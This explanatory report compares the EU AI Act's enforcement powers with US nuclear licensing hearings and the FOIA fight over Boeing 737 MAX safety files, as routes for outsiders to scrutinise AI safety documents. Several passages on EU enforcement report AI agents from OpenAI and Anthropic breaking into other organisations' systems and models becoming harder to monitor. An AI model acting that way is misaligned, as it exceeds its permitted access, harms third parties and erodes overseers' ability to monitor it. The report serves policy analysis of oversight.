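The Commission can check a company's confidentiality claims only after it has opened proceedings. It can then require the company to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every passage it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. It may also disclose information when there is an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object. SB 53 has no official who checks redactions in this way.

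### What the Commission can order

The Commission can demand documents under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may then ask for the model's weights, its source code and the same access that employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it must consider their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

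Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and can make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding. Withdrawal works well for a model that customers use over the internet, since the developer can switch it off, but the developer cannot retrieve copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

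These steps could take months, while a release takes a day. The Commission's implementing regulation therefore lets it order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows a breach. A developer would probably argue that such a ban goes beyond the procedural rules the Act allows the Commission to write. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it act sooner. An outsider can only urge the Commission to use the power.

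The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, 3% of 2024 revenue is about $10 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for documents or giving incomplete answers, so a company that might otherwise delay a report for commercial reasons has a strong incentive to answer once the Commission asks.

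### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect as planned on 2 August 2026, although the amending law postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The AI Office had 145 staff at the time, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

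The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that two groups received them. The first group was asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission has not named these developers, although its vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the most advanced models. The second group was more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

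The Commission has already acted on a large scale over missing documents. The missing document was the only one in the table that the Act itself requires developers to publish, so anyone can check online whether it is there. Outsiders can't check for a model report in the same way. The AI Office also treats complaints as confidential, so a dispute about a late or thin report could be under way without the public knowing.

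The best-known cases concern AI agents. In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during the summer. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by the broadcaster Euronews. By late November it had asked for more. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

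Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people who spoke to Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. The companies may rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission would probably answer that Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from using it. That argument is easier to make about a model already on sale than about an unreleased one, and at least one of OpenAI's two models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

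Campaign groups have so far worked mainly through open letters. In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for officials who can check claims about computing power and test results. Their letter may help build political support, but it does not oblige the Commission to answer.

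### Suing the Commission

If the Commission reads a poor model report and does nothing, or closes a case after accepting weak commitments, a campaign group would need standing in the EU's courts to have a judge review that choice. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a private person can challenge a decision addressed to someone else only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them.

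The test for individual concern comes from Plaumann v Commission (1963). Plaumann, a German company that imported clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let West Germany lower the duty on them. The Court of Justice held that a decision must affect the challenger because of attributes or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, much as its addressee is set apart. Plaumann's challenge failed because anyone could import clementines.

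The rule is hardest on people who object to a widely shared danger. In Stichting Greenpeace Council v Commission (1998), local residents and environmental groups challenged EU funding for two power stations in the Canary Islands. The Court dismissed the case because the residents were affected in the same way as anyone else living or working in the area, and the groups could not have a better claim than their members. In Carvalho v Parliament and Council (2021), families from several countries argued that climate change harmed each of them differently, and lost on the same ground. By this reasoning, almost nobody can sue over a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the danger is so widely shared.

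The EU's courts have kept the rule for decades partly because they expect most disputes to reach them through national courts, which can refer questions of EU law. That expectation is less realistic for AI models, because only the Commission supervises them and there will often be no national decision to challenge. The Treaty makes some general rules easier to challenge, but that doesn't cover a decision about one company's model.

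A downstream provider has a better chance. In Metro v Commission (1977), a wholesaler used its right under competition rules to complain about an electronics manufacturer's distribution system. The Commission approved the system, and the Court let the wholesaler challenge that decision. A downstream provider could argue that its right to complain under Article 89 entitles it to the same treatment, particularly if the Commission heard its views and then closed the case.

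If the Commission never makes a decision, a campaign group can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty. The group must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not defined its position within two months, the group has another two months to go to court. The courts expect the applicant to show that the missing decision would have been of direct and individual concern to it, so the Plaumann test applies again. The Commission can also end the case by replying, even with a refusal. In Star Fruit v Commission (1989), a banana trader wanted the Commission to take France to court, and the judges held that private parties cannot force the Commission to use a discretionary power. The implementing regulation provides only that the Commission "may" initiate proceedings against a model developer. In practice, a campaign group can expect at most a written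 answer under Article 265.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, does not apply the Plaumann test. Any citizen or resident of the EU, or any organisation registered there, can complain free of charge within two years of learning the facts, after first raising the matter with the institution. A group could complain that the Commission ignored its letters, gave no reasons or took too long. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files, and the privacy statement for downstream complaints mentions that they may reach her office. But her recommendations are not binding, and she cannot investigate the developer, overrule the Commission's judgement about a model's risks or order anyone to publish a report.

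## Nuclear licences and the interim storage case

A European campaign group can write to the European Commission about a dangerous AI model, but it can't become a party to the case. In American nuclear licensing, a group can become a party before the decision is final. Building a reactor or opening a separate store for spent fuel requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, anyone "whose interest may be affected" by a licence can ask for a hearing, and the NRC must admit that person as a party. A party can obtain the other side's documents, put forward witnesses, appeal to the commissioners who run the agency and then go to court.

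The NRC has attached demanding conditions to this right, and it rewrote many of its hearing rules in 2026. The new rules apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026. Cases announced earlier, including the Texas waste store case that reached the Supreme Court in 2025, follow the old procedure, which this section covers first.

### From notice to ruling

The applicant must first file an application with a safety analysis and an environmental report. The NRC then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. Under the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*, an outsider usually has at least 60 days from the notice to request a hearing, or only 20 for a licence transfer. The safety documents therefore exist before the filing window opens, whereas Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users three weeks before it published anything about the model's dangers.

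If the NRC publishes no notice in the Federal Register, the 60-day window can start on the day an outsider actually learns of the application, but it closes no later than 60 days after the NRC acts on the application. A similar rule for AI would have helped the organisations that learned from a newspaper that the White House had asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos Preview.

A panel of three judges, called an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, normally rules on the request. The judges work for the NRC but are independent of the staff who review the application, and usually include scientists or engineers as well as a lawyer. The main steps before a hearing are:

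| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Outsider asks for sensitive documents | 10 days from the notice |
| NRC staff decide whether to grant access | 10 days from the request |
| Outsider asks for a hearing and files objections | 60 days from the notice |
| Outsider files objections based on sensitive documents | 25 days from access, or the ordinary deadline if later |
| Applicant and NRC staff answer | 25 days from the request for a hearing |
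| Outsider replies | 7 days from the answer |
| Board rules | 45 days from the last reply, or from the end of any pre-hearing conference |

Without a conference, the board should rule within about four and a half months of the notice. A conference can add months, because the board's 45 days to rule start only when the conference ends.

### Proving an interest

The request must explain the outsider's property, financial or other interest in the case and how the decision could affect it. Boards generally look for a concrete injury that the licence could cause and that the board could prevent. The NRC borrowed this approach from the constitutional test for standing in federal courts, though the Constitution does not require an agency to use it.

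In cases about building or operating a reactor, the NRC presumes that anyone who lives within about 50 miles, or often spends time there, has standing, so they don't have to explain how radiation from an accident would reach them. This presumption comes from the NRC's past decisions, not from the section on standing in its rules. For other facilities, the distance depends on how far an accident could plausibly spread, so a neighbour may have to argue that they live close enough. A campaign group can rely on a member who has standing and has authorised the group to act for them.

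A state, county or tribe does not have to prove standing if the reactor is within its borders. But that exemption covers only "production or utilization" facilities, which include reactors but not stores for spent fuel. Texas would therefore have had to show how the store could affect it, which would not have been difficult.

A board may also admit someone who lacks standing if that person would help it reach a sound decision, but only after another outsider has been granted a hearing.

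The 50-mile presumption works because a reactor stays in one place and its dangers fade with distance. Living near an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon does not put a person at greater risk. A legislature creating a similar presumption for AI would have to choose another group, such as the operators of systems the model could attack.

### Writing an admissible objection

Besides showing standing, an outsider must submit at least one admissible "contention", a specific objection to the application. The petition must state the issue and its basis, and show that the issue is within the scope of the case and matters to a finding that the NRC has to make. It must also give the facts or expert opinions that support the objection, with references. To show a genuine dispute with the applicant, the outsider must point to the disputed passages or identify legally required information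 that the application leaves out.

An objection that simply said a reactor would be vulnerable to floods would fail, but a contention that the safety report relies on rainfall records ending in 1990 might succeed if it included a hydrologist's calculation that newer records imply a higher flood. The outsider must find that hydrologist within 60 days and cannot use the hearing's disclosure process to look for evidence, because that process starts only after a board admits a contention. A contention also cannot challenge the NRC's own regulations unless the agency grants a waiver.

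The NRC tightened this test in 1989, partly because it thought opponents were filing vague objections and then using hearings to look for evidence. A federal appeals court upheld the change the next year. The test filters out weak cases, but it also favours outsiders with money and expertise. The board does not help someone who has a sound suspicion but no evidence.

For anyone facing a withheld document, the most useful part of the nuclear licensing rules is that outsiders can object to an omission. They only have to show that the law requires the missing analysis, without guessing what it would find. The Midas Project could have framed its complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers this way, but California has no board to rule on it.

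Once a board admits a contention, the parties must hand over relevant documents without waiting for a request. The NRC's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012) changed the interval for updating these disclosures from 14 days to a month. Most hearings are fairly informal, with written evidence and questions from the judges. If a reactor case depends on an eyewitness's credibility or on someone's motives, the board can use a more formal procedure with depositions and cross-examination.

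### Late and secret documents

When an applicant supplies important information after the 60 days have passed, an outsider can still file a new contention by showing good cause. This requires that the information was previously unavailable, that it differs materially from what was available, and that the outsider files promptly once it appears. Boards have often treated filing within 30 days as prompt.

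This rule largely removes an applicant's advantage from publishing late, because the outsider gets a fresh chance to object to whatever is new. It does not help with a late document that only repeats old information, such as a new edition of a model card with the same results in a clearer layout. Google's second card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have satisfied the rule, because it reported specific tests that the first card had left out.

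Outsiders can also ask to see some documents that the NRC does not publish. In 2008 the NRC adopted rules for access to two kinds of sensitive but unclassified material: safeguards information, which covers the physical protection of nuclear sites, and other sensitive information such as trade secrets. The standard order that accompanies a notice gives a potential challenger ten days to apply. They must explain their interest in the case, why they need the material to take part, and why the public version is not enough.

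The NRC's staff then decide whether the person is likely to have standing and has a legitimate need for access. Anyone they approve signs a non-disclosure agreement or accepts a protective order, which merger reviews also use for trade secrets. Safeguards information also requires a background check. The challenger has 25 days after getting access to file contentions based on the material. Anyone the staff refuse can ask a judge to review the refusal, normally within five days.

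Ten days is very short for a residents' group that may not read the Federal Register. But the rest of the procedure answers the security argument for keeping AI safety documents from outsiders. The NRC also has to protect sensitive information, such as the layout of a plant's defences. It gives access to a few vetted people who can show that they need the material, and their deadline runs from when they receive it. The public still can't read the documents or any passages of the contention that rely on them.

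### The waste store in West Texas

American nuclear plants keep most of their spent fuel on site because the federal government has never opened a permanent repository. Interim Storage Partners, a joint venture of two nuclear companies, wanted to store some of it in Andrews County, Texas, near the New Mexico border. The NRC announced the application in August 2018. Environmental groups including Beyond Nuclear, the Sierra Club and Don't Waste Michigan asked for a hearing, as did Fasken Land and Minerals, which has oil and gas interests in the surrounding Permian Basin.

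A year later, the board had admitted only one contention from all these petitions, the Sierra Club's claim that the environmental report lacked information about two species of lizard. Interim Storage Partners supplied the information, the board dismissed the contention as moot, and the case ended without an evidentiary hearing. The club had wanted to stop the storage facility, but an objection to an omission lasts only until the applicant fills the gap.

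Beyond Nuclear objected that the proposed licence allowed the Department of Energy to own the fuel, which the Nuclear Waste Policy Act does not currently permit at such a site. The commissioners agreed that the Act does not permit this, but saw no genuine dispute because the licence also allowed the power companies to keep ownership.

Fasken's first petition failed because the board found none of its contentions admissible. After the NRC published a draft environmental statement in 2020, Fasken tried to reopen the case with a new contention. The board and then the commissioners rejected it as late and inadequate. A second chance based on new information is therefore harder to use than the rule's wording may suggest.

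Texas did not ask for a hearing. State officials objected to the storage facility in comments on the draft environmental statement. The NRC had to consider those comments, as it would anyone's, but commenting did not make Texas a party. In September 2021 the Texas legislature banned the storage of such waste in the state, with exceptions for existing reactors, and days later the NRC issued the licence. According to ELR's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the licence was for 40 years and renewable.

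### Who counts as a party

The Hobbs Act, which governs court challenges to many federal agencies, gives a "party aggrieved" by an NRC licence 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. Texas and Fasken sued in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. In 2023 that court held that the NRC had no power to license a private storage site away from a reactor. It allowed the case despite the Act's "party aggrieved" requirement, reasoning that anyone may challenge an agency for acting "ultra vires", or beyond its powers.

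In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that only the applicant and those who have successfully intervened are parties to a licensing case. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses* explains that Texas and Fasken were not parties because neither had intervened successfully.

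Fasken had a better claim than Texas because it had tried to join the licensing proceeding. Kavanaugh answered that anyone the NRC refuses to admit can ask a court to review the refusal. Fasken had done so in the federal appeals court in Washington, alongside the environmental groups, and lost in 2023. Because it was never admitted, it could not then challenge the licence itself in a different court.

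The majority also rejected the Fifth Circuit's use of ultra vires review to avoid the Hobbs Act's limit on who may sue. A court may hear an ultra vires claim only if the agency has violated a specific prohibition in a statute and the challenger has no other adequate route to review. Kavanaugh called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". Texas and Fasken had another route, which was to become parties to the licensing proceeding. If every claim that an agency had misread its statute counted as ultra vires, the Hobbs Act's limit would mean very little.

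Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought that Texas and Fasken had taken part in the licensing proceeding and were parties in the ordinary sense. The Atomic Energy Act gives any person whose interest may be affected a place in the proceeding, and in his view the NRC could not use its own procedural rules to exclude such people and then rely on their exclusion to avoid review. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), which filed a brief against the government's reading of the Hobbs Act, notes that Gorsuch cited its argument. Gorsuch would also have held the licence unlawful, because he read the Nuclear Waste Policy Act as allowing spent fuel to be stored only at reactors or at federal sites.

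The dissent identifies a real conflict of interest, since the agency helps to choose who can sue it. The Administrative Procedure Act's definition of a party also supports the dissent, because it includes someone "entitled as of right to be admitted". But someone has to decide who is entitled, and a court can review the NRC's decision. The majority's rule is therefore reasonable in Fasken's case. In Texas's case it is clearly right on the statute's wording, because the state never asked to be admitted, though it had lawyers, money and an obvious interest. *Supreme Court Confirms Limits of Federal Court Jurisdiction Regarding Nuclear Waste* (Haemer, 2025) is more critical of the advocacy and raises the possibility that it helped to lose the case.

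The Court did not decide whether the NRC may license such storage sites. Kavanaugh described the agency's long history of doing so, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that those remarks are not binding and considers the question still uncertain. A future opponent who intervenes properly could raise it.

The ruling would matter for AI if Congress set up a licensing system whose decisions were reviewed under the Hobbs Act. Commenting on a pending release would not then be enough to let campaigners sue over its approval. They would need a right to intervene and would have to use it on time.

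### Do hearings cause delay?

In March 2026 the NRC argued that contested cases had historically run well past the 12 to 18 months in which it must now decide most applications. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's commentary that calls the procedure formalistic and costly, adds that some of the litigation concerned issues with little effect on safety. The NRC's announcement of its final rule, carried by Newsroom America as *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), also says that earlier hearings "often took years", but it doesn't include their average length, the number of licences they delayed, or how often challengers succeeded.

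The Private Fuel Storage case partly supports the complaint. Private Fuel Storage, a group of power companies, applied in 1997 to store spent fuel on tribal land in Utah. The state intervened and argued, among other things, that fighter jets from a nearby air force base could crash into the casks. In 2003 the board agreed that the risk was too high for a licence without further proof. The applicant submitted evidence about how the casks would withstand a crash, won in 2005, and got its licence in 2006. The case took more than eight years, but it made the applicant analyse an accident that the board had found too likely to ignore. The store was never built, because the Interior Department refused the approvals it needed.

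Renewing the licences for Indian Point, a nuclear plant north of New York City, took even longer. Its owner applied in 2007 and got the new licences in 2018. But a plant that applies for renewal early enough can keep running while the NRC decides, so the delay did not shut the reactors. New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper used the years of litigation as leverage, and in 2017 the owner agreed to close the plant.

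Challengers rarely win outright. In 1997, for example, a board refused a licence for a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana after a residents' group argued, among other things, that the NRC's staff had not properly considered racial discrimination in the choice of site. The commissioners reversed part of the ruling, and the company abandoned the project in 1998.

In the Texas case, by contrast, the hearing process could not have held up the licence. There was never an evidentiary hearing, and the licence took three years from the notice because the NRC's staff had not finished their own safety and environmental reviews. The court case that followed put the licence in doubt for another 22 months.

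These cases are prominent, so they are weak evidence about typical ones. They suggest that a hearing can cause a long delay when a board admits a serious contention, and that many petitions never reach that stage.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Congress asked for faster hearings in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to streamline its public hearings. The agency had nine months to propose revised rules and 18 months to finish them, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

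The changes began in November 2025, when the NRC's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) repealed a few procedural rules at once and without asking for comments. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) explains that the NRC repealed them because it considered them either in conflict with statutes or duplicates of other requirements.

The Atomic Energy Act requires a "mandatory" hearing before the NRC grants a permit to build a reactor, even if nobody objects. The commissioners use these hearings to question their own staff. In April 2026 the NRC loosened the rules in *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) says the change allows an informal meeting instead. Contested hearings were not affected. The change matters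 most where no outsider can afford to intervene, because the mandatory hearing may then be the only public questioning the application gets.

The biggest change came in the final rule on contested hearings, published on 3 November 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls it the most significant revision since 2004. The NRC now sorts cases into three tracks by complexity. It expects to finish cases on the two slower tracks in roughly 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest cases in under six months. Judges can extend their deadlines for ruling on contentions only in extraordinary circumstances.

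A hearing will now start as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, without waiting for the staff to finish its technical review. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, told reporters that hearings would end at the same time as the staff's review or earlier, according to The Vanguard's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). This is a sensible way to save time, because contentions are about the application, which is already public. But the staff's review often produces new information, such as an applicant's answers to difficult questions, and some of it will now arrive when the hearing is nearly over.

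Under the reform, the NRC must state a "Standard Hearing Completion Date" in the hearing notice. After that date, an outsider with a new issue has to meet the test for reopening a closed record. The issue must be significant for safety or the environment, and the outsider must show, with sworn statements from qualified people, that it would probably have changed the result. A board can excuse lateness if the issue is exceptionally grave. Before the reform, an outsider whose case was still open normally needed only the three-part showing of good cause and an admissible contention.

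The reform therefore weakens the protection against late documents at the stage where that protection is most useful. An outsider will have to say how a document would have affected the decision, perhaps only weeks after first reading it. An applicant also has less reason to disclose awkward material quickly. The NRC can answer that every case needs an end date, and that opponents could otherwise prolong a hearing by raising one new contention after another. A fairer way to meet that concern would have been to extend the date whenever the applicant caused the delay.

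Outsiders will also receive fewer documents. The NRC's staff no longer have to produce a "hearing file", a collection of the main papers on the application, and the parties can leave out non-public drafts and some internal communications. Much of the rest will still be in the NRC's public database, but outsiders will have to find it themselves.

The NRC dropped two of its harsher proposals after public comments. One would have limited representation by non-lawyers, which small groups often depend on. The other would have made challengers argue the merits of a contention before a board had decided whether to admit it. The rules on standing and the basic test for a contention stay the same, except that petitioners must now identify the legal requirement at stake and say whether the application is inadequate or incomplete. The notice for each case will give the filing deadline, and a group that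 misses it has less chance of catching up under the new timetable.

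## The Boeing 737 MAX safety files

People admitted to a nuclear licensing case can sometimes read the applicant's sensitive documents under a duty of secrecy. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, holds no comparable hearing at which passengers can contest a design. To see the evidence that an aircraft is safe, they have to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. FlyersRights, an American passengers' group, requested the evidence for the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the aircraft crashed. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again while the request was in court, and the group lost its final appeal more than two and a half years later.

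### Two crashes and a software fix

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wings, which could make the plane stall in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down. Boeing told the FAA that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed turn that airline pilots would not normally make, and that pilots needed no special training for it. According to Judge David Tatel's opinion in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023), a Boeing employee then realised that MCAS was triggering at ordinary flying speeds. Boeing later admitted to prosecutors that it had not corrected what it had told the FAA.

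A false reading from a single sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. On 29 October 2018 a MAX crashed after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and told Boeing to change the design.

A manufacturer that makes a major design change has to show the FAA that the new design meets the agency's regulations and provide its "means of compliance", the methods and tests it used. Most of the evidence about the MCAS fix was therefore in documents Boeing had written.

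### What FlyersRights asked for and received

FlyersRights asked for records of the software changes, the flaws they were meant to correct, and any analysis of the costs and benefits of letting the MAX fly again. It requested an expedited answer and sued after about six weeks without the records. The FAA's first search found 49,000 pages. The group then narrowed its request to the records the FAA would rely on to decide whether to lift the grounding, which came to 86 records and 9,443 pages.

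The court ordered the FAA to show these records to Boeing, which objected to releasing information in 76 of them. According to the district court's ruling in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. et al v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Kollar-Kotelly, 2021), the FAA finished its release in September 2020. The documents in the last batch were redacted "almost in their entirety except for cover memos and transmittal letters". FlyersRights puts the redactions at over 99% of 8,000 pages.

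| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2019 | FlyersRights requests the records |
| 16 December 2019 | FlyersRights sues for them |
| September 2020 | FAA finishes releasing the redacted records |
| 18 November 2020 | FAA clears the MAX to fly |
| 8 March 2021 | Appeals court dismisses a separate challenge to the clearance |
| 16 September 2021 | District court rules for the FAA on the records |
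| 30 June 2023 | Appeals court upholds that ruling |

The FAA finished releasing documents two months before it cleared the aircraft, so a faster response would not have helped FlyersRights much unless it had also disclosed more. If the group had won in June 2023, its experts would have started checking an aircraft that US airlines had been flying for two and a half years.

### Boeing's secrets and the experts' questions

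Boeing argued that the records would show competitors its design details, testing processes and certification methods, which it had developed over decades. A paralegal at the company said that even the tables of contents were a "roadmap" to its methods. The FAA agreed that disclosure would harm Boeing's competitive position. It said that lighter redaction would have released only meaningless fragments, and that it had already published a plain-language description of its safety analysis.

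These reasons are convincing for drawings and engineering data, since Airbus would presumably like to know how Boeing wins approval for a design change. They are weaker for safety test results, because knowing whether and how quickly pilots recovered from a simulated MCAS failure would not help a competitor much.

Six aviation experts told the district court that without the withheld material they could not say whether the MAX was safe. The law firm Stinson's *DC Circuit is Considering Issuance of an Emergency Order* describes one problem that worried FlyersRights' experts. The redesigned system switches MCAS off when the signals that activate it disagree. The FAA maintained that the MAX needed MCAS to improve its handling when the nose rose too far, but also that pilots could fly it safely with MCAS off. The experts wanted to know what would happen if MCAS switched off just when it was needed,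 a question that a description in layman's terms could not settle. The FAA said it had tested the system, but FlyersRights said the agency had not disclosed how it ran the test or the specific results.

The experts also had a reason to distrust the tests. In December 2020 a Senate committee reported a whistleblower's account that Boeing officials had tipped off test pilots before a crucial test of their reaction times. In the FAA's favour, several foreign aviation authorities ordered the same software update, though foreign regulators had also accepted the original design.

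Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly said she appreciated the group's wish to analyse the aircraft's safety independently, but held that the documents' importance to outside scrutiny "has no bearing" on whether the Freedom of Information Act requires their release. The Act's exemption for business information does not weigh secrecy against public safety, whereas European rules favour disclosure of some safety studies.

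### How the Supreme Court widened Exemption 4

Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information obtained from an outside person. The Act does not define "confidential". From 1974, courts generally applied a test from National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton to information that companies had to supply, as Yale Journal on Regulation's *Food Marketing Institute* explains. Under that test, information was confidential if disclosing it would make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

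The Supreme Court abandoned this test on 24 June 2019, four months before FlyersRights made its request. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much individual shops took in food stamps. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media, the Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy, but did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the ruling, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Stephen Breyer and two colleagues would also have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Breyer objected that the majority let business and government keep information from the public whenever both wanted to.

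Under the old test, FlyersRights could have used its experts as witnesses to dispute, document by document, whether disclosure would harm Boeing competitively. Boeing might still have won on most of the engineering data. Under the new test, the group accepted that Boeing customarily kept the information private, so it could argue only about what the government had promised.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion, suggested that assurances of privacy encourage businesses to cooperate and supply useful information. That reasoning applies better to shops that choose to accept food stamps than to Boeing, which had to satisfy the FAA before the MAX could fly again. Boeing had also not been candid about MCAS, despite the prospect of confidentiality.

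Requesters can also invoke a 2016 amendment to the Act, which lets agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection (2019), a federal district judge in Washington interpreted the amendment as requiring much the same harm that Breyer had wanted to require. FlyersRights did not appeal on this ground.

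Even before Argus Leader, the law strongly protected test results that AI developers hand over voluntarily. In Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington held that information supplied voluntarily was confidential if the supplier did not customarily release it to the public. Argus Leader gave similar protection to documents that a company must submit, so a compulsory licence for AI models would not make the developer's file public unless Congress required it.

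### Promises of transparency

FlyersRights argued that Boeing could not have expected secrecy, because both the company and the FAA had publicly promised openness. The FAA administrator told a House committee that "transparency" and "open and honest communication" were among the keys to restoring trust in the agency and the aircraft. Boeing's chief executive promised "the most open book the world has ever seen" on the subject.

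Both sides accepted that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if it submits documents after the government has explicitly said it will publish them. Tatel, writing for all three appeals judges, held that the statements fell far short of that. Nobody had mentioned the disputed documents, and a promise by Boeing's chief executive could not commit the FAA to release anything. FAA policy also barred staff from releasing proprietary information without the applicant's written permission. Kollar-Kotelly had found further assurances of confidentiality in an FAA circular and in a 1982 agreement between the agency and Boeing.

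FlyersRights replied that the policy promised only to follow the law and did not settle what the law required. But the judges' conclusion is hard to fault, since officials can be open about a process without publishing every document involved. Google's critics faced a similar problem with the Seoul commitments.

The FAA's policy also allowed Boeing to consent in writing. If its chief executive had meant the promise literally, the company could have withdrawn its objections to the 76 records, or at least to the test results in them. It gave up only the objections that FAA staff had rejected. A legislature that wants AI safety reports to be public could avoid this dispute by specifying which documents an agency will publish before any developer submits them.

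### The FAA's own comments

FlyersRights had a more promising argument about four documents containing the FAA's comments on Boeing's work. Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from a person outside the government, and FAA staff had written these comments. The comments might also have shown how hard the agency had questioned Boeing. The FAA withheld two of the documents in full, totaling 79 pages, and released the other two, totaling eight pages, with redactions.

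The appeals court had held in Gulf & Western v. United States (1979) that the exemption still protects a company's information when an agency includes it in its own documents. FlyersRights wanted to limit this to documents that repeat or summarise the information, not those that analyse it. Tatel rejected the distinction because it does not appear in the Act. The test is whether releasing the comments would reveal the company's confidential information, and an FAA official had sworn that they would reveal Boeing's technical data and methods.

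Tatel added that agencies will often be able to release part of such comments and must explain why if they cannot. He thought the FAA understood the difference between comments it could release in part and those it could not, because it had released two of the four documents in part. But the courts based their findings on sworn statements and an index of the documents. They presume that an agency has released everything it reasonably can unless the requester produces some evidence otherwise. A requester who has seen only blacked-out pages will rarely have any.

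Someone who asked for the US government's own test results on an AI model would have a better argument than FlyersRights did, because officials who test a model produce new information, whereas the FAA was commenting on papers Boeing had submitted. The developer would probably answer that the results reveal confidential facts about its model, and the government could also claim that results from tests of hacking ability are classified.

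FlyersRights also argued that Boeing's means of compliance had become a kind of secret law, which agencies are not allowed to make. The court disagreed because the methods were specific to the 737 MAX and bound nobody else. The FAA does publish some methods it has accepted for general use.

### The challenge to the clearance

In early December 2020 FlyersRights also asked the appeals court to review the clearance itself. This was a better way to challenge secret evidence, because a court reviewing a decision needs to see what the agency relied on. In 2017 the same court had ruled in the group's favour in a case about shrinking airline seats. The FAA had refused to regulate seat size, relying on evacuation tests it would not disclose, and the judges would not defer to evidence they could not see. Stinson considered the MAX case different because the FAA had published a good deal of evidence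 for its decision.

A lawyer who posts on a pilots' forum as WillowRun 6-3 (2021) quoted a passage from FlyersRights' brief. It said the FAA had indicated that, if the case went ahead, the agency would show the withheld data to the judges under seal and to FlyersRights under a protective order. The group's experts might then have been able to study the tests.

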